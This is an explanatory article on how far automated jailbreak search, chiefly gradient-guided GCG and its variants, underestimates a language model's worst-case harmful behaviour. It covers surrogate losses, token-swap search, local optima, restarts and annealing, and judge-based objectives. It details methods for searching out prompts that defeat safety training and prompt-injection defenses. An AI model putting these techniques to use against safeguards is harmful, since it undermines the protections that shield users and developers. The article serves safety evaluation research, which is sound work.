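# How Far Automated Jailbreak Search May Underestimate a Language Model's Worst-Case Behavior

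## What do "worst case" and "lower bound" mean here?

Automated jailbreak search is a family of methods in which a computer looks for inputs that make a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Companies and outside researchers use these methods to test how well safety training holds up. The most harmful input a search finds proves that the model can behave at least that badly. It is much harder to determine whether some other input would do far worse. Answering that question requires definitions, because "worst case" and "bound" refer to several different quantities in the published work.

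### Models, prompts and attacks

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the input text, called the prompt, to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because the pick is random, the same prompt can produce many different answers. The operator controls how much they vary, mainly through a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the procedure always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

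A model trained only on internet text will continue almost any prompt, so developers add safety training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the two usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns to produce answers that are rated highly by a second model, which is trained on comparisons to predict people's preferences. Both stages make harmful answers less likely but not impossible.

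A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. Red-teaming is the broader practice of attacking a system to learn how it fails. *STAR* (2024) adopts a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that covers structured probing for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. People can do this probing by hand, but in automated search an algorithm does it.

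How good the search algorithm can be depends on its access to the model. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge and often can only send prompts and read answers. White-box access allows a search to compute gradients, which estimate how small changes in the input would affect the output. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the best-known gradient-based search, changes one token at a time and uses gradients to choose which changes to try. Access doesn't change how the model responds to a given prompt, so if two attackers are allowed to send the same prompts, the worst case is the same for both. The attacker with the weights has a better chance of finding it.

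Much of the evidence on prompt search comes from a neighboring problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. NIST attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes jailbreaks and injections as two settings for the same kind of attack, one with a malicious user and one with a malicious third party. The search problem is nearly identical in both. Part of the prompt is fixed, the attacker controls the rest, and the algorithm searches for the tokens that make some chosen text most probable. GCG began as a jailbreak method, and others later adapted it to injection, as *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

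In injection experiments, the chosen text is often a harmless phrase. These experiments therefore can't measure how dangerous a model's answers can get, but they can measure whether a search finds attacks that exist. Carlini and colleagues tested attacks on non-toxic target strings for this purpose. Results on SecAlign, a fine-tuning defense that teaches a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, therefore count as evidence about jailbreak search. The success percentages do not carry over, because ignoring a stray instruction and refusing a dangerous request are different learned behaviors.

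### Harm probability, worst case and bounds

Fix a model, its sampling settings and a rule for which answers count as harmful. The harm probability of a prompt x is then

p(x) = the chance that the model's sampled answer to x is harmful.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same quantity "elicitation probability". They found many prompts for which it is small but not zero, including jailbreaks that the model refused on most tries. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled repeatedly with prompts and settings fixed, and measured failure rates of about 6.8% at temperature 0.7 and 7.6% at temperature 1.0. Estimates from only a few samples were near zero. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that p(x) is low. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial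 Attacks Against Large Language Models*, argue that attacks aimed at one greedy answer overestimate robustness.

A harm rate also depends on more than the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists four other factors: the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol.

The worst case is the highest harm probability in the prompt set S, meaning all the inputs the attacker is allowed to use:

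p* = max p(x) over all x in S.

A model's worst case has no definite value unless the prompt set S is specified. Adding prompts to S can raise p* but never lower it. Research on image classifiers customarily allows the attacker to alter a picture only slightly. Pandya and colleagues point out that text has no such natural limit, because models accept tens of thousands of tokens and a long hidden passage in a web page may well go unnoticed.

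Even when prompts are short, the set of possible prompts is enormous. With 25 free tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000^25 = 10^125 possible prompts, or about 2^415 (Pandya and colleagues print 2^450, an error that doesn't affect their argument). Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. A machine that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10^98 of the 25-token set. Any practical search can test only a tiny fraction of S, so its results depend on how well it chooses which prompts to test.

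Since p* is a maximum, every prompt x in S satisfies

p(x) ≤ p*.

We can learn about the worst case from a jailbreak only because of this inequality. If someone finds a prompt with harm probability 0.35, then p* is at least 0.35, whether the prompt came from a gradient method, a patient human or luck. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any attack on an image classifier gives a lower bound on the true risk. Che and colleagues apply this point to language models and conclude that tests on inputs and outputs can only bound the worst behavior from below.

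Suppose a search tries a million prompts and the best of them has harm probability 0.01. The inequality then gives only p* ≥ 0.01. Two models could behave identically on those million prompts while one has a worst case of 0.01 and the other has a worst case of 1, reached at a prompt nobody tried. An upper bound needs an argument that covers all of S, such as a mathematical proof. In 2023, after existing attacks had missed prompts that the researchers knew existed, Carlini and colleagues concluded that an attack's failure does not prove a model is safe. A failed search can still be evidence about p* if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and probably not against a safe one, but it does not set an upper bound.

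In the older literature, whether a successful attack gives an upper or a lower bound depends on the quantity being measured. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, measures robustness, so an attack gives an upper bound and a proof gives a lower bound. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) counts errors, so an attack gives a lower bound and a proof gives an upper bound. Harm works the same way as errors, so jailbreaks give lower bounds on it and proofs give upper bounds. For example, a prompt with harm probability 0.35 shows that the worst case is at least 0.35 or, equivalently, that robustness is at most 0.65 if it is defined as 1 − p*.

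### Worst prompt, worst prompts on average, worst answer

Papers on jailbreaks usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained an answer judged harmful, rather than an estimate of p*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, find this name misleading because the rate counts goals reached, not attacks that worked. Each request r has its own set of prompts, such as the request followed by every permitted suffix, and therefore its own worst case, p*(r). If an attack found the best prompt for every request and sampled one answer to each prompt, its expected success rate would be the average of p*(r) over the requests.

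That average can be far below the maximum. For example, if one of ten requests has a worst case of 0.95 and the other nine have 0.05, the average is 0.14. Someone worried about a single catastrophic request needs to know the 0.95, which can't be inferred from a 14% success rate.

Drawing several answers per request changes the quantity again. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 0.01, where 90 tries raise the chance to about 60%. In the ten-request example, 50 tries per request would raise the expected success rate from 14% to 93% with the same model and prompts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, and the baseline run produced no successes.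 With 100 answers per request, a language model acting as judge found a success on half of the requests, and a crude check for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes.

Comparisons between attacks go wrong in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for a method that only varies the sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. The two percentages estimate different things, so the gap between them cannot show which attack finds worse prompts.

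Jones and colleagues define another maximum, the "worst-query risk", which is the highest harm probability among n prompts drawn at random from some distribution. It measures how bad the worst of, for example, the next million queries in deployment will be. If the distribution only produces prompts in S, the worst-query risk cannot exceed p*, but it can be much lower, because random draws can miss harmful prompts that an attacker could find by searching.

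All these quantities treat harm as yes or no, so a prompt that yields something mildly objectionable nine times in ten counts as worse than one that yields usable instructions for a lethal weapon one time in twenty. StrongREJECT, whose instructions Nguyen and colleagues gave to their judge, instead grades answers. It assigns zero to a refusal and otherwise averages ratings for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Nguyen and colleagues then converted the grade back to yes or no by counting scores above 0.5 as successes. One could keep the grade and define the worst case as the highest *expected* score of any prompt. Defining it as the most severe answer a model could possibly give would not distinguish between models, because every text is a possible answer unless the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens. Without such settings, every token has some positive probability at every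 step.

### Four parts of the shortfall

The shortfall is p* − m, where m is the harm probability that a tester measures for the prompt the search returned. Uesato and colleagues studied a version of this difference, averaged over inputs, and named it "obscurity to an adversary". They could not compute it because the true risk is unknown, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the difference. PixelDefend, a defense for image classifiers, kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but fell below 10% under their attack, so the original evaluation had overestimated accuracy under attack by at least 65 percentage points.

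A single total does not show where the error came from. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) splits the error for image classifiers into three parts, one for each compromise that makes the calculation feasible. The tester replaces the full set of inputs with a smaller one, replaces the real goal with a loss that is easier to optimize, and optimizes that loss imperfectly. Language models need a fourth part because a classifier outputs its label directly, whereas the probability of harm has to be estimated from a sample of answers and a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer is harmful.

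Three prompts mark the steps between p* and m. The search covers only some part of S. Let A be the most harmful prompt in that part. Let B be the prompt there with the lowest surrogate loss, which is the quantity the search minimizes in place of harm, usually the negative log-probability of a chosen opening of the answer. Carlini and colleagues explain the substitution: judging a full answer means generating it token by token, while the probability of a short opening takes a single pass through the model, and a model that starts on harmful text tends to go on with it. Let C be the prompt that the search actually returns. Then

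p* − m = (p* − p(A)) + (p(A) − p(B)) + (p(B) − p(C)) + (p(C) − m).

In the sum, p(A), p(B) and p(C) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Suppose, hypothetically, that the true worst case is 0.95, p(A) = 0.80, p(B) = 0.60 and p(C) = 0.35, while the tester measures 0.40.

| Part | Cause | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction gap | The search covers only part of the prompt set | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 |
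| Objective gap | The search minimizes the surrogate loss, when harm is what matters | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| Search gap | The search misses the best prompt for the surrogate loss | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
| Measurement error | The measured value differs from the true harm probability of the prompt found | 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05 |
| Total shortfall | | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |

The restriction gap and the objective gap cannot be negative, because p* is the maximum over all of S and p(A) is the maximum over the part searched. The search gap can be negative because B is the best prompt for the surrogate loss, and a search that misses B may find a more harmful prompt. If C's harm probability had been 0.70, the search gap would have been −0.10. The objective and search gaps add up to p(A) − p(C), which is never negative, so a negative search gap can at most cancel the objective gap.

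Measurement error can also take either sign, and a negative error, which makes the measured value too high, is more awkward here. A lenient judge or a lucky sample turned 0.35 into 0.40, which is still a valid lower bound if the worst case is 0.95. If the worst case were 0.38, the tester would be reporting a "lower bound" above it. The inequality p(x) ≤ p* holds for a prompt's true harm probability, but it holds for a measured value only if the measurement is sound.

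In practice the tester sees only the 0.40. This matters when deciding how to improve a test, because using more computing power on the same search addresses only one of the four parts. In the example, a flawless optimizer would return B and raise the harm probability from 0.35 to 0.60. Reaching 0.80 would require a different loss, and reaching 0.95 would require searching prompts that the original set-up left out.

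## How does gradient-guided prompt search work, and where does it get stuck?

No practical method is guaranteed to find the prompt with the lowest surrogate loss for a language model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced GCG, which often works. When it fails, it is usually because it changes one token at a time and misses better prompts that take several changes to reach, or because random choices led the search in a poor direction.

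### One step of GCG

The attacker starts with a fixed harmful request and a suffix of 20 tokens, which can initially be identical punctuation marks. The attacker then tries to choose tokens that make the model open its answer with a target string, a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. Zou and colleagues include the restatement because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make an agreeable first word more likely.

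For a prompt x and target tokens y₁ to y_H, the surrogate loss is

L(x) = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})].

The sum in brackets is the log-probability of the whole target. A loss of 0 means the model is certain to open with the target, a loss of 0.69 means it has a one in two chance of doing so, and a loss of 6.9 means a one in a thousand chance.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million ways to change one token of the suffix, and computing the loss for each would take two million passes through the model at every step. GCG avoids this by using a gradient. The model represents each token as an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. We can write the choice of token at one position as a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in the chosen token's slot and a 0 in every other slot. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives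 the chosen token's embedding. Because this multiplication is differentiable, a single backward pass through the model gives the slope of the loss for every slot, including the slots of tokens that the prompt does not contain.

Let v be the embedding of the current token, w the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to v. The first-order estimate of the swap's effect is

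change in loss ≈ g · (w − v).

The estimate assumes that the slope of the loss stays constant between the old token and the new one. The estimate is crude, but one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute it for all two million swaps.

At each of the 20 positions, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimates, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps. It then draws 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's list. GCG runs the model on all 512 resulting prompts to compute their exact losses. It keeps the prompt with the lowest loss, so the gradient only influences which prompts get tested. The next step starts from that prompt with a fresh gradient.

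The standard run in the paper evaluates 512 prompts at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 6% of these are repeats. There are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible suffixes, so a run tests roughly one in 4 × 10^94 of them.

At most 20 swaps separate any two 20-token suffixes, and GCG makes 500, so it could reach the best suffix from any starting point if it made the right ones. It can miss them because it makes a swap only if the swap is on the shortlist, appears in the random batch, and immediately beats the other 511 candidates. A particular shortlisted swap has about a 10% chance of appearing in a given batch.

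### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

The swap estimate is older than jailbreaking. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to change single characters in news stories so that a classifier would assign the stories to the wrong topic. The estimate made it unnecessary to test every possible change separately.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, applied the idea to a benign task, finding prompts that bring out what a language model has learned. They described prompting as giving a lower bound on what a model "knows", because a badly worded prompt can fail to draw out a fact the model has learned. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for one position, scores each one exactly and keeps the best.

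GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in spreading its batch of candidates over all positions, while AutoPrompt picks one position before testing any. This small change had a large effect when Zou and colleagues used each method to try to make a model reproduce 100 harmful strings word for word, with the same number of evaluations per step. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt succeeded with 3 strings and GCG with 57. On Vicuna-7B, the counts were 25 and 88. PEZ and GBDA, which optimize a continuous stand-in for the prompt, succeeded with none on either model. A tester who had only AutoPrompt would have concluded that Llama-2 was almost immune, yet for at least 54 of the 97 strings AutoPrompt missed, a working prompt existed in the set it was searching.

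### Local optima

A prompt is a local optimum under one-token swaps if no change to a single token improves it. The global optimum is the best prompt of all. A search that accepts only improving swaps stops at the first local optimum it reaches, even if the global optimum is much better.

Two positions and two tokens are enough to show the problem. Suppose that the search maximizes harm directly, so that there is no objective gap, and that the four possible prompts have these harm probabilities:

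| | Second token A | Second token B |
|---|---|---|
| **First token A** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **First token B** | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A search that starts at AA can move only to AB or BA. Both score lower, so it stays at AA and reports 0.10. The worst case is 0.90, at BB. The 0.80 shortfall is entirely a search gap, and running the search for longer would not reduce it.

Adding up the effects of single swaps doesn't help either. Each swap to B lowers harm by 0.05, so the sum predicts 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 for BB. A first-order estimate has the same problem because it has no term for how two tokens interact. Such interactions are common in language. For example, changing "New York" to "Los Angeles" one word at a time produces "Los York" or "New Angeles" along the way.

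GCG, as published, is slightly less strict than this, because it moves to the best prompt in the batch even if that prompt is worse than the current one. In the example, if the batch did not include the option of keeping A, GCG would have to move from AA to AB or BA, and from there its best move is BB. But with a third position, it can still get stuck. Suppose AAA has a harm probability of 0.10, prompts with one B have 0.05, prompts with two Bs have 0.04, and BBB has 0.90. From AAA, the search must move to a prompt with one B. Its best move from there is back to AAA, so it goes back and forth, and it escapes only if the random batch happens to leave out the move back to AAA.

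A tester watching the loss during a run can't easily tell whether the search is approaching the global optimum or moving around near a poor local one. Zou and colleagues' loss curves fall quickly at first and then slowly, and either kind of search would produce that shape.

### How much do the gradients help?

A linear estimate is reliable for small changes, but replacing a token is rarely a small change, because tokens are discrete and their embeddings may lie far apart. Li and colleagues compared GCG's predicted ranking of the shortlisted swaps with the true ranking and found a coefficient of 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

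One reason is that the estimate rewards distance. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the product g · (w − v) combines how well a swap lines up with the direction in which the loss falls and how far the swap moves. If the gradient has length 1, a token at distance 10 with an alignment of only 0.3 gets a predicted improvement of 3, while a token at distance 2 with an alignment of 0.9 gets 1.8. The closer token ranks lower, although the straight-line assumption is much safer over the shorter distance. When Li and colleagues added a penalty for distance, the agreement rose from 0.044 to 0.285.

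These figures describe the order of tokens within the shortlist. The shortlist as a whole could still be much better than a random selection. Pandya and colleagues tested this using the prompt-injection defense SecAlign.

SecAlign uses reserved tokens to mark where the user's instructions end and the data begins, and filters them out of incoming data so that an attacker cannot fake the boundary. It then fine-tunes the model with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer follows the trusted instruction and ignores any instruction in the data. In the SecAlign paper's own tests, GCG almost never succeeded against SecAlign, but it succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ, a related defense that trains on examples of correct behavior without preference pairs.

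Pandya and colleagues took 50 tasks from SecAlign's evaluation setting, each with a hidden instruction to print a harmless word, and let the attacker choose 20 further tokens. They compared ordinary GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist 256 tokens per position, with an unguided version that picked the 256 tokens at random. The two versions were otherwise identical, with 500 steps, 512 exact evaluations per step and the same random starting suffix.

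The gradients made little difference. With one pair of runs per task, the guided search ended with a loss 0.7 higher on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 8.4. When Pandya and colleagues averaged more runs per task, up to five, the guided search's loss was 0.2 lower on average, and the standard deviation fell to 2.5. With 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 0.7. The gradients could therefore have lowered the typical loss by as much as 0.9, which would make the target about two and a half times as likely, or raised it slightly. Chance had a much larger effect, since a difference of 8.4 between two runs corresponds to a factor of more than 4,000 in the target's probability.

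Pandya and colleagues suspect that the target-string loss provides little useful gradient information, and they later replaced it with a loss based on the model's attention. Their comparison covers a single short target and models trained to resist exactly this kind of attack, so gradients may be more useful elsewhere. Li and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B, which has no such defense, suggest that they are, at least when the search can test few candidates. With 64 candidates per step, GCG reached an average loss of 0.350. The loss fell to 0.268 when Li and colleagues added the distance penalty, favored swaps with better estimates and stopped the search from testing the same suffix twice. With the standard 512 candidates per step, the two versions nearly tied at 0.247 and 0.244. Better ranking reduces the number of evaluations needed, but computing the exact loss for a large enough batch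 seems to make up for poor ranking.

Li and colleagues also tried the distance penalty and the preference for better estimates without a record of tested suffixes. The loss rose to 0.563, far worse than plain GCG's. The search probably kept returning to the same few prompts, as in the three-token example.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) reports a similar mixture of signal and noise in a different task, finding prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activations that responds to some pattern in the text. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranks of GCG's shortlist, but the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The gradient-based scores were also too low for some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

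### Same start, different result

GCG draws its batches at random, so two runs from the same starting prompt can diverge early and end with different prompts. To measure how much runs differ, Cardoso and colleagues chose 50 features of the model Gemma 2 2B, most of them difficult for GCG, and two starting prompts. One was text written by a language model, which had given the best average result in earlier runs, and the other was a string of random tokens, which had given the worst. They ran GCG three times from each.

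Runs from the same starting prompt ended with clearly different activations. The median spread was 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the feature's strongest activation on a large collection of ordinary text. The better starting prompt beat the one with the worst record in 62% of comparisons, so a good start helps but does not guarantee a win.

These searches used only 32 candidates per step, compared with GCG's usual 512, and Cardoso and colleagues deliberately chose hard features, so the exact figures may not apply to jailbreaks. But Pandya and colleagues' experiment used the full budget, and the large differences between its runs support the same conclusion.

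Comparing runs can show that a search got stuck. If one run reaches a loss of 1 and another stops at 3, the second missed the global minimum by at least 2, and someone who had made only that run would not have known. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because ten runs that all stop at 3 may have found the global minimum or may have reached the same local minimum, one that many starting points lead to.

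### When local search comes with a guarantee

In some problems, improving one thing at a time provably gets close to the best solution. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) examines when this holds for attacks on text. The attacker may replace up to m words of a document, choosing each replacement from a short list, and tries to maximize a classifier's score for the wrong label.

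This problem is provably NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. An attack on a particular model could still be easy if its score had a helpful structure.

One such structure is submodularity, the mathematical form of diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by replacing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if, whenever S is contained in a larger set T and the word i is in neither,

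f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T).

Letting the attacker change one more word adds at least as much to f when few words are already open to change as when more are. Letting the attacker change more words never lowers f, since the attacker can leave them as they are.

If f is submodular, a greedy algorithm that always adds the most valuable word obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible improvement. To see why, suppose the best set of m words would raise the current score by D. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding these words separately total at least D, so at least one word gains D/m or more. The greedy choice is at least as good, so each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to the optimum. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

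With a guarantee of this kind, a red-teaming search would give an upper bound on the worst case as well as a lower one. If a greedy search raised the harm probability from 0.10 to 0.30 with m changes, that improvement of 0.20 would be at least 63% of the largest improvement possible with m changes. The worst case within those m changes could then be no higher than 0.10 + 0.20/0.63, or about 0.42.

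In the two-token example, returns increase rather than diminish. Letting the attacker change only the first token of AA adds nothing, because the attacker does best to leave it alone. When the second token is also free to change, letting the attacker change the first adds 0.80. So f is not submodular, and a greedy search can miss almost all of the possible gain.

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of neural network, both much simpler than a language model. The first is a convolutional network, which processes a text through small windows of words. The proof requires that the windows do not overlap, that the last layer has no negative weights, and that every permitted replacement raises the output of every filter. The second is a recurrent network that processes a text word by word and whose memory is a single number. For this network, the proof requires positive weights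 and an activation function that flattens out as its input grows.

No comparable guarantee is known for the transformers behind current language models, and there is good reason to doubt that one holds in general. Transformers have both positive and negative weights, and they store much more information about a text than a single number can hold. Attention also makes each token's influence depend on the others, so two tokens can together have an effect that neither has alone. GCG also differs from the greedy algorithm in the theorem because it tests a random sample of swaps and may overwrite its earlier choices.

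### Restarts, annealing and larger neighborhoods

The simplest remedy for a bad local optimum is to restart the search from a different point. In the two-token example, a search that starts at AB, BA or BB ends at BB, so a random start succeeds three times out of four. Repeating the search independently raises the odds of success, just as sampling more answers to one prompt does. If each run has a 10% chance of reaching the best region, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs will reach it.

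Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, tested whether several short runs work better than one long run. Their method normally makes ten runs of 30 updates each, then continues the four most promising for another 50 each, for a total of 500 updates. They varied the number of initial runs but kept the total fixed. For GCG and two of its variants, several runs did better than one, and the results often peaked at around ten. Beyond that, the gains were uneven, perhaps because too few updates remained to develop good candidates. They measured how often the finished suffixes succeeded on seven models other than the one used in the search, so the results reflect how well the attacks transfer as well as how well the search works.

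Restarts help little if the best region is tiny. If a single run has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a thousand runs have only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose three specific tokens, each in a specific position, are harmful only in combination. A search that follows improvements needs to start with at least two of them in place. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance that a random suffix does so is about three in ten billion.

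Better starting points can raise these odds. Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts with a beam search, which extends many partial prompts in parallel and keeps the most promising. It then improves them in separate groups so that they don't all become variants of one prompt. ADAPT found a stronger prompt than GCG for 70.4% of 486 features. Other researchers start from suffixes that worked on an earlier training checkpoint of the same model. All these methods depend on knowing something about where good prompts lie, so they may do no better than a random start if the worst prompt is unlike any seen before.

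Simulated annealing lets a search temporarily accept worse solutions. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, compares the search to a hiker looking for the lowest point in a landscape. A hiker who only walks downhill gets stuck in the first valley. Annealing allows occasional uphill steps, with a probability that depends on a "temperature". The temperature starts high, so the hiker roams widely, and then falls according to a schedule. The textbook recommends trying several schedules for each problem, because the best one is not known in advance.

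Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, added annealing to GCG. Their version draws the shortlist at random, favoring candidates with better estimates, and sometimes moves to a prompt other than the one with the lowest loss in the batch. On Llama-3.2-1B, the attack success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6%, counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The gain is about as large as the standard deviation of the original figure, 5.1 points. When GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful, the rate stayed at about 40%, with any change within the margin of error. Doubling the setting that controls how readily the search accepts worse prompts lowered both rates.

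This modest result is not surprising. An uphill step helps if a short climb leads to a deeper valley, as it does from AA to BB. But if a combination of tokens has no effect until it is complete, the search gets no signal that it is getting closer. When the combination is three particular tokens, only three of the two million possible swaps at the first step bring the search closer, and they score no better than the rest.

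The third remedy is to change several tokens at once, which widens the search to more prompts near the current one. Lei and colleagues compared three attacks on a convolutional classifier, allowing each to replace up to 20% of the words. One relied entirely on the linear estimate. Another measured the actual effect of replacements, one word at a time. Their own method used gradients to choose up to five influential words, then tested combinations of replacements.

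| Task | Linear estimate only | One word at a time | Up to five words at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Exact testing and testing words in combination each made a large difference. Noise in the classifier explains part of the gain from combinations, however. Lei and colleagues left some randomness switched on, and they note that the effect of a single word was hard to tell apart from this noise.

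Keeping several candidates between steps has a similar benefit. When Ebrahimi and colleagues ran HotFlip with a beam search that kept ten candidates, it fooled their classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when they required the classifier to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. A greedy search was less effective, especially when they required high confidence. A beam search can keep a prompt that looks mediocre now but turns out well two changes later, as long as it ranks among the top ten.

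For a language model, larger neighborhoods quickly become too big to search. A suffix of 20 tokens has about two million one-token neighbors but nearly two trillion two-token neighbors. Even if the search considers only the 256 shortlisted tokens at each position, there are about 12.5 million pairs, and testing them all for a single step would take as much compute as 49 standard GCG runs. The gradient can't reliably narrow them down, because its estimate for a pair is the sum of two separate estimates, and for BB that sum was wrong. Even a search that tested every pair would miss three tokens that are harmful only together.

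## Does the search pursue the right goal over the right prompts?

Even a perfect optimizer would leave two gaps. The objective gap exists because the search aims for a response that opens with a set phrase instead of a harmful one, and the restriction gap exists because it tries only short suffixes to a single message.

### Why an opening phrase misleads

An opening phrase is a convenient target because it gives the search a signal from the first step. A safety-trained model refuses almost every early candidate, so a judge would score nearly all of them as harmless, and the scores would not distinguish the ones that came closer to working. Even among refused candidates, the probability of the phrase can rise from one in a billion to one in a million, which the search can measure.

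But the search can raise this probability without raising the harm probability. Let T stand for an answer that opens with the target phrase. Then

p(x) = P(T | x) · P(harm | T, x) + P(not T | x) · P(harm | not T, x).

GCG tries to increase only P(T | x). Suppose it compares two hypothetical prompts:

| | Chance of the target opening | Chance of harm with that opening | Chance of harm with any other opening | Harm probability |
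|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| **Prompt 2** | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.615 |

The surrogate loss is 0.11 for prompt 1 and 3.0 for prompt 2. GCG therefore selects prompt 1, although prompt 2 is almost seven times as likely to produce harm.

Both kinds of mistake can happen with real models. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a better than 60% chance of opening with the target, after which the model finished its answer harmlessly. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the target often became probable quickly for Gemma-7b, but the model refused right after producing it. This happened only when a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator,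 told the model to be safe. Geisler and colleagues also found the opposite mistake, in answers that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful information.

Adding up the loss over all the target's tokens can also hide which tokens are unlikely. Each token's loss is calculated as if the model had already produced the target tokens before it. Suppose one suffix gives the first token a 5% chance and makes the rest nearly certain, for a total loss of 3.0. Another gives each of ten tokens a 70% chance, for a total of 3.6. The first suffix has the lower loss, but 95% of the time the model will start some other way, probably with a refusal. With the second suffix, the model usually starts agreeably and may go on to comply in its own words.

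Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that low-loss suffixes that failed had a much higher loss on the first token than on later ones. To test how well the loss predicts a suffix's success, they ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 30 harmful requests, using 1,000 steps with 256 candidates per step. The lowest-loss suffix worked for 20% of the requests. When they tried every candidate the search had generated, at least one worked for 77%, and these requests had an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes each.

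The loss is more useful than this comparison suggests, because the comparison sets one try against about a quarter of a million. Across all 30 requests, about 4% of the candidates worked, so the candidate with the lowest loss was about five times as likely to work as one chosen at random. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), a follow-up, calls the loss "neither sufficient nor necessary" for a jailbreak, which is consistent with the loss being a useful but unreliable guide.

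Liao and Sun also trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on the successful suffixes to write new ones. With 200 suffixes per request, it succeeded on 99 of 100 test requests. They had chosen 56 of the 100 because none of GCG's candidates had worked on them. So for at least 55 requests, working suffixes existed that GCG had never generated, and choosing better among its candidates would not have helped.

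### Optimizing judged harm

Geisler and colleagues replaced the opening phrase with harm itself, as scored by a judge. Let R(y) be the judge's estimate of the probability that answer y is harmful. The search looks for the prompt x in S that maximizes

E[R(y)], where y is an answer sampled from the model given x.

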